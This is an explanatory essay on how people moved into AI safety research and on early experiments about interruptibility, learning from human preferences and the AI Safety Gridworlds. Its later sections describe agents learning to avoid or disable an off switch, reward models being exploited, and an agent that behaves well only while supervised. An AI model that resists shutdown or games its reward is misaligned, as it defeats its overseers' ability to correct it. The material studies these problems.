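Richard Ngo is known more for philosophical analysis than for experiments, though he gained practical experience of machine learning as a research engineer at DeepMind. He later worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI. His report *AGI Safety from First Principles* restates the case for concern in terms of modern machine learning, and he designed a course that introduces newcomers to the field. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, an interview with Filan, he compared his research to bungee jumping, because he goes as high as he can into abstraction, then drops to touch the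 ground and carries what he finds back up.

Russell, at CHAI, proposed that an AI system should be uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to find out. Ngo thought this did not address the main difficulty. Designers still need some signal that points the system towards human preferences, and in Russell's scheme that signal depends on a model of how people choose their actions. The models Ngo had seen were far too simple for this purpose. Shah's project had tried to fill this gap, with disappointing results. Ngo was speaking after Shah's experiments, so he may partly have been describing a difficulty that researchers had already run into. But his argument explains why the difficulty matters for a whole family of proposals, which one set of experiments could not establish.

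Filan also asked Ngo why most of his colleagues at the labs did not work on existential risk. Ngo thought many of them were cautious about very abstract arguments, and that this was partly justified because such arguments can easily fool people. He guessed that they mainly lacked an instinctive sense that the claim was crazy and would be enormously important if true. Joseph had that reaction at GiveWell. He lost debates about superintelligence to people who had thought about it for longer, which is not strong evidence that they were right, but it kept him interested until he changed careers.

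### What the doctorates provided

Doctorates let Krueger, Shah and Farquhar choose their own problems for several years. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan argue that a PhD is the best training for a research lead, who sets a direction for others, mainly because of the supervision. A student working alone may need six months to discover that an idea doesn't work, while a good supervisor can often see it in a weekly meeting. At those rates, a student would learn ten such lessons in five years alone and more than two hundred with a supervisor.

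Gleave had enjoyed his own doctorate, but he concedes that a supervisor who knows nothing about alignment can teach a student to get results but not to judge whether they matter for safety. He also concedes that people learn engineering faster in a company, and that a doctorate, which takes about five years, is a poor choice for anyone who expects transformative AI within that time. Critics replied that many doctorates teach bad habits, such as writing to sound clever. Gleave answered that even a mediocre programme trains students to run an experiment several times and report the margin of error, which he often found missing from safety research by people without that training.

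Joseph's path was less direct than it looks, and it saved him little time. He began learning machine learning research within months of Shah's move to CHAI, and Shah was still a student in March 2020, two months before Joseph started at OpenAI. Shah had a head start from three years of graduate computer science before he changed subject, but Joseph had spent two and a half years at Vicarious and been turned down twice. He did gain experience building systems. He told 80,000 Hours that a new idea for a model's design takes an hour to think of and about a week to implement. Most of the people on his team at Anthropic were stronger at engineering than at research.

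Krueger's strongest reason for staying at a university was the number of people he could train. In *AI x-risk reduction*, a 2021 post about his choice, he estimated that a professor could produce about ten new researchers in five years and someone in industry about three. If these researchers trained others at the same rate as their mentors, the professor's ten would produce 100 more in the next five years and the other three would produce nine. If the professor's ten all left for industry, they would produce 30. One commenter, probably Shah, doubted this argument because he expected the field to grow mainly through good research that gave newcomers something to work on, and thought they could find supervision in ordinary doctoral programmes. Krueger also admitted to personal reasons for his choice, since he did not much like coding or the idea of having a boss.

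He also had political reasons. A tenured professor can criticise technology companies, and he thought radical measures that threatened their business were probably necessary. Similar concerns have since arisen about publishing research. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start.

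These three gave up less computing power by studying at a university than a student would today. When they began their doctorates, between 2013 and 2017, a university lab could train respectable networks. Transformer reports that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. It also puts the average computer science stipend at about a fifth of the median salary for OpenAI's technical staff. Even inside the companies, some employees have little more access to the best models than academics do. Still, Krueger told the magazine that many researchers now feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced systems.

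The labs' needs have changed too. Shah told Wiblin that his team at DeepMind had plenty of ideas, and that the hard part was adding a safety measure to a model without making it worse at the hundred or so other things it has to do well. Over the previous year or two he had come to want more people who would "do the obvious thing and land it", and fewer who would look for the ideal solution and write a paper about it.

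## How newcomers learned deep learning, who paid and whom the labs wanted

Daniel Ziegler joined OpenAI's safety team in May 2018 as its first research engineer, a job building and running experiments. In January he had known only the basics of machine learning, and he learned most of what he needed in about six weeks of full-time study. He and Catherine Olsson, an engineer who, like Ziegler, had left a doctorate for OpenAI, then explained publicly how he had done it so that others could try the same.

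### Six weeks and a reading list

Ziegler studied computer science at MIT. Like Jan Leike, he began in formal verification, where he helped prove that a file system would never lose its users' data. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *PhD or programming?*, that he came to AI safety through effective altruism. He had heard about the subject for years, and near the end of his degree, while looking for a career that would do some good, he became convinced that AI might soon change the world enormously. By this account, his concern came before any serious work in machine learning.

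He applied for doctorates in machine learning, and Stanford accepted him although he had no real experience in the field. He went on leave after two weeks. He had a lot of catching up to do and no safety research ideas that he expected to make much difference. A medical scare that proved to be a false alarm added to the strain. He spent a couple of months on small projects, including some work for CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Rohin Shah was a student, and then decided that he liked building software enough to look for an engineering job.

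Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, told him what to study. He sent Ziegler a list of about 50 key papers in deep reinforcement learning, compiled by his colleague Joshua Achiam, with the advice to read them all and implement some. Ziegler set to work with a housemate. Olsson described their method in 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), a guide for people who wanted to follow him. They got through 20 to 30 of the papers, spending about an hour and a half reading each one alone and half an hour discussing it. They spent most of their effort on programming, which went roughly like this:

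1. They picked a well-known algorithm and wrote it from the description in the paper. They built DQN, DeepMind's Atari program, with some later improvements. They also built several policy gradient methods, which adjust the probability of each action directly. One of these was PPO, an algorithm from OpenAI.
2. They tried it on an easy task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and then on harder ones such as Breakout. "Easy" depends on the algorithm, since the pole has to stay up for a long time and some methods cope badly with that.
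3. Once it partly worked, they looked for the remaining bugs by rereading the code and by measuring what was happening inside the agent. They resisted the temptation just to adjust the settings until the score improved.
4. For PPO, they compared their version with OpenAI's public code, to find the details that the paper had left out.

Each algorithm took two to ten days. In some weeks they worked twelve hours a day, and because they slept at different times, at least one of them was at the keyboard for about sixteen hours.

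Ziegler then received offers from both OpenAI and MIRI. He chose OpenAI because he wanted to experiment on the kind of system he thought people would probably build in the next couple of decades. He admitted that his knowledge was still shaky and that he had glossed over some of the basics in his interviews. He later wished he had spent a little more time on the mathematics, although in the job he used only elementary probability, linear algebra and enough calculus to understand a gradient, the direction in which to adjust a network's numbers to improve its result. Leike and Paul Christiano knew far more mathematics than this. A theorist who wanted Ziegler's job would have needed more practice at training networks.

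### Why reproducing a paper became the test

Amodei gave similar advice to anyone who wondered whether they were suited to research. He suggested that they implement the models in some recent papers and see how quickly they could do it and whether they enjoyed it. Christiano suggested much the same test for research engineers.

Reproducing a paper's results appealed to learners partly because they could compare their score with the published one and tell whether they had succeeded. Olsson told people to stop trying to "learn reinforcement learning", which has no clear end, and to try to get DQN working on Atari. The exercise was also close to the job itself. Ziegler guessed that about three-quarters of a machine learning researcher's work is the same as an engineer's: writing models, running them and finding out why they fail. The labs also had few other ways to judge people in 2018. Undergraduates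 were only starting to graduate with a focus on machine learning, so nearly everyone in the field had come from other fields and had gaps in their knowledge.

Leike thought the test left out too much. He told Wiblin and Harris in March 2018 that better signs of a researcher were thinking about unsolved questions in their spare time and being able to explain a new idea clearly to people who did not yet understand it. Researchers at DeepMind could leave most of the implementing to engineers, whereas OpenAI's team was hiring people to do what those engineers did, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds.

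### Bugs that give no warning

When an ordinary program produces a wrong number, a programmer can often step through it and find the line that caused the error. A neural network with a fault may still run and learn something, but less than it should.

Ziegler and his housemate lost a week to such a fault in PPO. An agent that learns by trial and error has to keep trying different actions, so programmers often add a bonus for unpredictability, which they measure by entropy. With two actions, an agent that chooses evenly between them has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that takes the same action 99 times in 100 has about 0.08 bits. Their agent's entropy kept collapsing, even when they turned the bonus up as far as it would go.

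The cause was a function in TensorFlow, the software library they were using. It compares two sets of probabilities, $p$ and $q$, by computing

$$C(p,q)=-\sum_i p_i\log q_i .$$

A programmer who supplies the agent's own probabilities as both $p$ and $q$ gets back the entropy, apart from the choice of units. To learn from the bonus, the network also needs to know how $C$ would change if it slightly altered its output $z_i$ for each action. The old version of the function ignored the effect of such a change on $p$. The effect through $q$ is

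$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i}=q_i-p_i ,$$

and since $p$ and $q$ are the same probabilities, this is zero for every action. A bonus a thousand times larger would still be multiplying zero. The function would have gone on reporting the correct entropy all the while, with no error message.

The pair also found that their PPO scored well below OpenAI's version because the two programs prepared the Atari screen differently. OpenAI's code turned the picture grey, merged pairs of frames and stacked four of the merged frames. These details mattered more than some of the bugs. Olsson said papers often omit such details, and she learned more from reading published code line by line. Anyone trying to reproduce a paper from its text alone could therefore fail without making a mistake.

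### Eight months and $850

Matthew Rahtz recorded what it took to reproduce a deep learning paper in his spare time. He chose the 2017 paper by Christiano, Leike and others, in which an agent learns from people's choices between pairs of video clips. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018), he says he wanted to improve his machine learning skills and does not mention any fear of AI. His account is good evidence about reproducing papers as a way to learn, but it does not show that he came to deep learning from alignment.

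Rahtz's pessimistic estimate was three months, but he took eight. Getting the code to work in even a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing it.

One mistake held Rahtz up for about two months. Networks learn badly if their inputs vary wildly in size, so programmers normalise them, which means rescaling them to a standard range. Rahtz had done this for the part of the system that chose actions but forgotten it for the part that predicted people's judgements. The predictor's accuracy looked fine. He found the fault only because he tried giving the network the difference between successive frames, which removes the background and anything else that has not moved. This worked much better than it should have, and wondering why led him to the missing step. When he later corrected a different error, training stopped working altogether.

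Some of his training runs took ten hours. At first he tried each new idea as soon as he had it, checked the result the next morning and then tried another, and he could lose a week this way. He did better once he spent hours, sometimes days, working out what might be wrong before starting a run. He also began keeping a detailed log because he could no longer remember what he had tried.

He spent about $850 on rented computers, for 442 hours on graphics processors and thousands of hours on ordinary processors, and also used his university's machines for free. Much of the cost came from discovering, near the end, that a run that had worked could fail when repeated with the same settings. He repeated one such run three times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the network's starting values and the agent's chance choices. Only one of the three runs succeeded, though the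 task was just to move a dot to the middle of a square.

If a correct program succeeds with one seed in three, the chance that three runs all fail is $(2/3)^3$, or about 30 per cent, so a learner could easily conclude that the program is broken. It takes ten runs to bring the chance that all of them fail below 2 per cent. Rahtz put the cost of a ten-hour run on the game Pong at about $5, so testing a single idea with ten runs would cost $50. Published results had the same weakness. Some of the standard test games were partly random, and many papers reported too few runs to show whether a new method was better or only luckier. A learner who could not match a paper's score might have a bug, or the published score might have come from a lucky seed.

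Rahtz concluded that the project had made him a much better engineer but had hardly improved his research ability, which was what he had wanted to improve. He thought the harder part of research was finding ideas that were both interesting and feasible, and that he might have learned more about this by reading influential papers and writing critiques of them. His experience supports Leike's reservation about the test. It also suggests that the reading list suited Ziegler partly because he was applying for a job implementing other people's ideas.

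### Olsson's route and her guide

Olsson got into OpenAI without having to reproduce any papers. She had studied computer science and brain science at MIT and was three years into a doctorate in computational neuroscience at New York University, but found it solitary and slow. In the spring of 2016 she wrote to Greg Brockman, an OpenAI founder she knew slightly from MIT, to ask whether he had any jobs. OpenAI had her build an interface for one of its tools as a trial, which she could do in the afternoons and evenings, and then hired her as a software engineer.

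She later worked on agents that learned to play the computer game Dota 2 by playing against copies of themselves. An agent wins about half its games against its own copy however good it becomes, so her system tracked improvement by matching each version against earlier and later ones.

She said she wanted to join the rise of deep learning "just for ordinary reasons of career prestige and high pay". Many of her friends were worried about the long-term effects of AI, and she thought she might as well go somewhere that people were discussing them. At OpenAI she found that very few people were thinking seriously about the long term, and she became more worried herself, about surveillance and conflict between states as well as existential risk. Her account is easy to believe, because she had nothing to gain by telling an audience of altruists that she had been after prestige and money. By this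 account she does not count as an alignment theorist who retrained, since OpenAI hired her for her programming and her concern grew once she was there, as Lila Ibrahim's had at DeepMind.

By November 2018 Olsson was working on adversarial examples at Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups. The guide she wrote that month was for people who could already program well enough to pass a Google interview. She advised them to learn the basics from an online course, read a few dozen papers in one subfield and reimplement a few of its main algorithms. She said they did not need to work on safety yet, and she thought well-established algorithms were better for learning. She also advised them to send their plan to the team they hoped to join before starting, because people outside the labs tended to set themselves enormous, unnecessary reading lists.

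She estimated that the programming stage would take at least 200 hours. Six ordinary working weeks come to 240 hours, and Ziegler often worked much longer days. If Rahtz kept to about an hour a day, as his advice suggests, his eight months also come to about 240 hours. How many weeks or months people needed depended largely on whether they could afford to stop doing other things.

Olsson guessed that most software developers could make the change if they had the time. The evidence was thin. She and Ziegler had both succeeded, but Ziegler did not think many other people had tried. He knew of a couple of good engineers who did trials with OpenAI's safety team, found machine learning too much of a pain and gave up. One of them went to work for MIRI. Olsson also stressed that she had been lucky, because in a different year OpenAI might not have been hiring people like her.

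### Who paid

Ziegler said he was privileged to be able to spend a couple of months trying. 80,000 Hours recommended that people without savings apply to a grant programme run by the effective altruism movement, when it was open.

MIRI set up its own programme for programmers and other technical people who were thinking of moving into AI safety. Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism, supported it with a $150,000 grant in June 2018, according to the foundation Good Ventures' record of the grant, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*. MIRI planned to give each person a stipend and guidance for three to six months so that they could leave their jobs.

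By 2019 MIRI had given three people stipends to learn machine learning, all of whom it had met while recruiting. Two had finished, and both had reproduced several papers on deep reinforcement learning, although some of MIRI's own researchers doubted that anyone could align deep learning systems. One of the two got a job in AI safety. The other became a data scientist and hoped to move into safety later. Two people are too few to give a success rate, but the programme is unusually clear evidence of recruitment because it was meant mainly for people who were already fairly sure they wanted to work on AI safety.

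Open Philanthropy also funded students who already worked on machine learning or close to it. In May 2018, the date given in *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*, it awarded fellowships to seven doctoral students. It chose them from more than 180 applicants, partly for their academic record and partly for their interest in making the long-term effects of AI central to their research. The fellowships came to about $1,245,000 over five years, or nearly $178,000 each, so the average fellowship was larger than MIRI's whole retraining grant.

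In the biographies that Open Philanthropy published, the fellows sound like reliability researchers and other ordinary machine learning scientists. Aditi Raghunathan wanted to make systems provably reliable under attack, and Felix Berkenkamp was working on robots that could learn safely. Chris Maddison had been a founding member of the AlphaGo project. Noam Brown had built the first program to beat top professionals at no-limit poker. None of the biographies mentions existential risk. The fellows had told Open Philanthropy that they were interested in the long term, but applicants for a generous fellowship have an obvious reason to say so. The fellowship could interest machine learning researchers in existential risk, whereas MIRI paid stipends so that people who mostly worried about it already could learn machine learning.

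Open Philanthropy spent a further $159,000 or so on scholarships for two early-career AI researchers. It described the purpose as supporting people who were both qualified and "value-aligned", a combination the labs were also looking for.

### Whom the labs wanted

Leike said in March 2018 that DeepMind's safety team most needed people with a doctorate in machine learning, or equivalent experience, who were also excited about safety. It would have hired more if it could have found them. He thought the lack of people was a much more serious problem than any lack of money. He cared more about skills than the degree, but he had noticed that people who tried to do safety research independently early in their careers tended not to succeed.

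OpenAI's safety team had about six members in late 2018 and a different shortage. Its researchers had more ideas than they could test, and when Ziegler arrived he took over programming that Christiano and his colleague Geoffrey Irving had been doing themselves. He thought that without him the team would have gone at least another half-year with one engineer fewer. It was also looking for a general software engineer, who could build a website for collecting people's judgements or make experiments run faster without knowing any machine learning. The vacancies in Olsson's guide show how much requirements varied:

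| Employer | Whom it was looking for in November 2018 | Machine learning experience |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety team | A general software engineer | Not required |
| OpenAI's safety team | Engineers for alignment and interpretability | Expected |
| DeepMind | Research engineers for AGI safety and for robustness | Expected |
| Google AI | Research software engineers, some on robustness or human feedback | Expected |
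| CHAI | Research engineers for visits of one or two years | Expected |
| MIRI | Software engineers | Not required |
| Ought | Research engineers who liked functional programming and compilers | Not required |

It is not very surprising that the two organisations on the list that doubted or stood apart from mainstream deep learning research were willing to take people who knew no deep learning. OpenAI's first vacancy is more informative, because it shows that a lab at the centre of the field was prepared to hire for general programming ability and an interest in safety.

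Labs needed people to train newcomers, which limited how many they could hire. Olsson said that her team at Google Brain had plenty more work it could do, but that the people who knew how to do it were already spending as much time teaching others as they wanted to.

### Did the newcomers speed up AI?

Some people who worried about AI also worried that this kind of retraining could make powerful AI arrive sooner, leaving less time to learn how to control it. Somebody who can make PPO work can use it to test a safety idea or to build a more powerful agent, and the labs were short of such people for both purposes. Nicholas Joseph's move from OpenAI's safety team to pre-training at Anthropic shows how someone with good intentions could end up helping to build more powerful AI.

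Leike answered in 2018 that people overemphasised the danger and should not worry too much about it. In his experience, the more common mistake was rushing into safety research before learning how to do research. He advised people to build their skills first, even if that meant working on ordinary machine learning for a while.

This is sensible advice for one student, whose exercises would hardly affect the pace of AI, but it does not address what happens when hundreds of people take it and many of them join the companies building the most advanced systems. Ziegler and Olsson discussed with Wiblin and Harris the harder case of someone who cares about safety but works on capabilities at a lab. Ziegler saw some value in this, because sympathetic colleagues helped a safety team to be taken seriously, but he thought working on safety directly was significantly better. Olsson said more bluntly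 that "abstractly caring about something" was not a plan for having an impact. She said such a person would need, for instance, to become an expert on how organisations make safe decisions and then get into a position to influence them.

The question was still open in 2026. In a later review, 80,000 Hours still recommended the career but warned that working at a leading lab carries some risk of doing harm. ARENA, a training programme in London, accepts that the skills it teaches are useful for both AI safety and general AI development. It tries to manage the problem by choosing people who seem likely to go into safety. This depends on how well ARENA can predict applicants' careers, and it would probably have accepted Joseph.

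Anthropic's fellowships make it harder to separate safety research from work on building more capable models. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a university careers notice, lists separate tracks for AI safety, AI security, reinforcement learning, economics and policy, and the performance of machine learning systems. Faster training could help a safety experiment, but it would also help to build the next model. Anthropic has advertised for fellows who would be interested in a permanent job at the company and who want to reduce catastrophic risks, the same motive that brought Ziegler to OpenAI.

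### What the programmes of 2026 kept

ARENA's course is the closest to Ziegler's six weeks. It ran for five weeks in May and June 2026, and participants still built DQN and PPO. Their average self-rated confidence in building a DQN agent rose from 3.3 out of 10 beforehand to 7.9 afterwards. They worked in pairs, as Ziegler and his housemate had, though an algorithm now matches partners using their daily feedback. Only one of the five weeks was spent on reinforcement learning. The rest went to neural networks, how language models work internally, tests of what those models can do, and a final project.

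Participants thought they would have needed nearly ten weeks to learn the same material alone. One doubted that the course was much faster than studying alone, but valued it for providing the structure and motivation to learn the material at all. Ziegler got that structure and motivation from Amodei's list and a housemate.

The newcomers have changed more than the exercises. ARENA received 571 applications and made 30 or 35 offers (it reports both figures), and 26 people finished. Twelve of them held or were working towards a doctorate, eight were already doing AI safety work or fellowships, and only one was employed as a software engineer when the course began. By the end, six had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up, but all six had secured them before the course started. ARENA may still have made them better at those jobs.

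The labs now run such programmes too. More than 200 people have joined Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025. Fellows spend four months on a research project with a mentor from the company, and they need neither a doctorate nor previous experience in machine learning. Anthropic reports that more than 65 per cent have published work from the fellowship and that more than 35 per cent later joined the company to work on safety. Leike, who now works at Anthropic, recommends the programme in its advertisement. Each fellow gets about $15,000 a month for computing. The four-month total of about $60,000 is roughly 70 times what Rahtz spent in eight months.

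MATS pairs its fellows with established researchers from several labs and non-profits. It pays a stipend of $19,200, plus housing, meals and $24,000 for computing. According to MATS, 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. When MATS asked alumni in a 2025 survey how the programme had helped them, they mentioned better skills 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a reference from a mentor 21 times. Respondents chose to take part and were probably doing better than most. Even so, these programmes seem to provide not only training but also recommendations and contacts, which Olsson and Ziegler had got informally from Brockman and Amodei.

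According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, the programme received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 cohort and made 126 offers. A language model graded applicants for experimental work, with research skill counting for 50 per cent of the score, technical skill for 35 per cent and soft skills for 15 per cent. Machine learning engineering, which Ziegler spent six weeks learning, made up half of the technical mark, or 17.5 per cent of the total score, while mathematics made up 7 per cent of the total.

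MATS also multiplied the score for research experience in distant subjects by 0.6, so an applicant with a perfect research record on file systems, for example, would get 30 points instead of 50. Full marks for machine learning engineering would not make up the difference. Applicants who get far enough in the selection for the January 2027 cohort face a more direct test, a three-to-five-hour coding assessment. By comparison, Ziegler and his housemate typically needed two days to get the basics of one paper working.

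## What the theorists' ideas became in deep learning experiments

Alignment writers had argued since at least 2008 that a very capable AI system would have a reason to resist shutdown, because it would expect less reward if it were off. From 2016, some people who took such arguments seriously began to restate them as machine learning problems and, where they could, to run experiments. Their most influential work was on a method for training systems on human judgements, which OpenAI later used for ChatGPT, though the method's basic design was older than their involvement.

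### Learning not to avoid the off switch

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) used the example of a warehouse robot to show how interruptions can teach an agent behavior that nobody intended. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside, because its owners care more about the boxes outside. But it rains half the time, and then somebody has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it gets no reward. Ignoring the time it takes to go out, carrying boxes is now worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Another robot might learn to disable the button used to shut it down.

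Laurent Orseau was by then at DeepMind, and Stuart Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and was affiliated with MIRI. They called an agent safely interruptible if, no matter how people have interrupted it in the past, it ends up acting as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Such an agent neither avoids nor seeks interruptions.

The idea came from alignment theory. Armstrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others had written a paper in 2015 on corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept correction, and MIRI (2016), in *new paper safely interruptible agents*, called the new work "a new angle of attack" on that problem. The tools were two standard reinforcement learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward that follows from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step they move the estimate towards a target:

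$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward the agent has just received, $s'$ is its new situation and $\gamma$ is the discount on future reward. Q-learning uses the value of the best action in the new situation, whatever the agent does next. Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, even if a person forced it.

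One of the paper's proofs uses a small example. An agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 a step, or go to a second place and earn 1 a step. In the second place, a person may force it to take a step that pays nothing. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 and nobody interrupts, going is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which comes to 2, and staying is worth 1.8. The agent should therefore go. The forced step pays nothing now and leaves at most 2 to come, which the discount halves to 1, so the targets for going are:

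| | If the agent acts freely in the second place | If a person interrupts it there |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |
| Sarsa | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | at most 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |

If a person interrupts half the time, Sarsa's estimate for going settles at 1.75 or less. Since staying is worth 1.8, the agent learns to keep away from the place where people can interrupt it. Q-learning's estimate remains 2. A small change gives Sarsa the same result as Q-learning. After an interruption, the program updates its estimate with an action the agent would have chosen itself, instead of the forced one.

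Orseau and Armstrong also proved a version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They couldn't use AIXI, because Orseau had shown in 2013 that it does not always learn to act optimally, so they adapted an agent designed by Hutter and a colleague. This was their answer to the claim that a superintelligent agent would inevitably resist shutdown. It is a counterexample to the strongest form of that claim but doesn't show that agents built in other ways would accept interruption.

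The guarantee doesn't mean that the button works every time, because an agent has to keep exploring to learn. In the proof for the idealised agent, the chance that the button fails after $t$ steps is $1/\log(t+1)$. With natural logarithms, that is still about 7 per cent after a million steps. The paper also assumes that the designers have given the agent the right reward, and it leaves open how to handle interruptions that the agent knows of in advance, such as a shutdown at two o'clock every night. It was also unclear whether the result could extend to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly rather than through a table of values. OpenAI later used a method of that kind to train language models.

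Newspapers described the work as Google's "big red button". *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) pointed out that this was misleading, because anyone can install an off switch, and the hard part is training an agent that does not learn to avoid it.

### Learning a goal from pairs of video clips

Orseau and Armstrong took the reward as given. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Shane Legg, Dario Amodei and two colleagues worked on where the reward should come from. Nobody knows how to write a formula, in terms of a robot's sensors, that rewards it for scrambling an egg properly, and a simple substitute may reward something else. But most people can recognise a scrambled egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore trained one neural network to predict which behaviour people would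 prefer and a second to earn a high score from the first. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts in its environment and learns, by ordinary reinforcement learning, to get as much predicted reward as it can.
2. The program picks pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
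3. The reward model learns from all the choices people have made so far, and its new predictions go back to the agent.

The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number. If the numbers add up to $R_1$ for the first clip and $R_2$ for the second, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

With predicted rewards of 2 and 1, this probability is $e^2/(e^2+e)$, or about 73 per cent. Only the difference matters, so 12 and 11 would give the same answer. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second, in which case training adjusts the network more. People make mistakes even on easy comparisons, so the researchers assumed that one answer in ten was random, which lowers the 73 per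 cent to about 71.

They first tried the method on tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its progress. They then tried it on behaviours for which nobody had written a score.

| Task | Comparisons by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true score |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Good on some games, well short of ordinary training on others |
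| Backflip by a one-legged simulated robot | 900, in under an hour | The robot flips, lands upright and repeats |
| A two-legged simulated robot running on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Learned |
| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Mostly learned, but changes of background confused the agent |

People judged less than 1 per cent of what the agents did. Contractors usually took three to five seconds to make a comparison, so a task whose score was hidden from the agent needed between half an hour and five hours of their time. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated that computing cost about $25 and 5,000 judgements cost about $36 at the American minimum wage. That made human feedback affordable for deep reinforcement learning, which might need thousands of hours of play.

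Training agents on people's judgements sometimes worked better than training them on the game's built-in score. In Enduro, an agent that moves at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it has little to learn from. People gave the agent they were training credit for getting closer to overtaking, and it beat an agent trained on the real score with a similar algorithm. In Q*bert, by contrast, an agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

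The measured results are less convincing than the videos. Each result with real human feedback came from a single run, and Matthew Rahtz's later attempt to reproduce the method showed how much the results can depend on the random seed. The researchers also supplied the feedback for the backflip and the other new behaviours, so these examples don't show that an untrained person could have taught the system the same things. But the backflip showed that a person could teach a deep learning system a goal that nobody had managed to write down.

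The most useful result for alignment was a failure that occurred when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start and then stopped. The agent sometimes learned to play Pong without losing or scoring points, and it kept up the same rally indefinitely. Leike explained to Wiblin and Harris that as the agent improves, it reaches situations unlike any that people have judged, and the reward model scores them with full confidence despite having no basis for doing so.

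Leike later described a clearer case to the Future of Life Institute. In the Atari game Hero, a player earns points by shooting spiders. An agent learned to stand close to a spider, start to fire and turn away, so that the shot missed. The reward model scored the miss as a hit, and since the spider survived, the agent could do it again. Like the circling boat, the agent exploited a faulty score, but this score came from a network trained on human judgement. The remedy was to keep asking people to judge clips of the agent's play, so that they could mark down the missed shots and the reward model could learn to tell them from hits.

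### Two lines of ancestry

Christiano and colleagues cite Bostrom, Stuart Russell and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for the concern that a system's objective may not match human values, and say that communicating people's real objectives to agents would be a significant step towards addressing it. They spend two sentences of the introduction on this concern and much longer on earlier methods, nearly all from robotics and reinforcement learning.

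By their own account, the algorithm follows the same basic approach as work that Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag published from 2012, in which an agent learns from a person's rankings of its behaviour. Its method of asking for comparisons closely follows one that Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli published, also in 2012. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had trained agents on human feedback since 2009, and their system also learned a reward function. The preference formula is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and chess ratings use a similar idea.

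The new contribution was scale. Akrour's group had worked on small problems and on systems that could move in four independent ways, and had described the relevant features by hand. Wilson's group had tested its method on simulated judgements. The 2017 robots could move in dozens of ways, and the Atari agents worked from the screen. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group but used less than ten times as much human time, because they showed people short clips instead of whole performances.

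Alignment theorists did the engineering to make an existing idea, learning from human preferences, work with the most powerful learning systems available. They had a particular reason to want this. Machine learning researchers wanted it for their own reason, which was that a useful robot has to be able to learn tasks like cleaning a table. The paper gives both reasons, and either would have justified the experiments.

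### Nine small worlds with a hidden score

The influence of alignment theory is easier to see in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017). Four of its eight authors (Leike, Legg, Orseau and Tom Everitt) came from universal AI theory, and they chose the problems with very powerful future agents in mind. One environment, developed with people at MIRI, concerns an agent that behaves well only when a supervisor is present, which relates to what Bostrom had called a treacherous turn. Other problems, such as data unlike the training data, were already familiar in machine learning.

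Each environment is a grid of at most ten by ten squares. The agent sees a reward, as in any reinforcement learning problem, but the researchers also keep a second score, hidden from the agent, that measures what they really want. They call a task a robustness problem when the reward and the score are the same, because the difficulty is in earning the reward, and a specification problem when they differ, because an agent can earn the reward and still do the wrong thing.

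In the off-switch environment, an agent has to walk through a warehouse to a goal. Reaching it pays 50, and every step costs 1. The direct route passes through a square where, half the time, the system interrupts the agent and holds it until the episode ends at step 100. The agent can prevent this by making a detour to step on a button that disables the interruptions. Suppose, for illustration, that the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour makes it 14. The hidden score leaves out interrupted episodes, so that an agent has nothing to gain from preventing them:

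| | Average reward, which the agent sees | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | ½ × (50 − 10) + ½ × (−100) = −30 | 50 − 10 = 40 |
| Disable the interruptions first | 50 − 14 = 36 | 50 − 14 = 36 |

An agent that pursues reward will try to press the button. Doing so lowers the hidden score only slightly, so an important difference in behaviour can produce only a small gap in that score.

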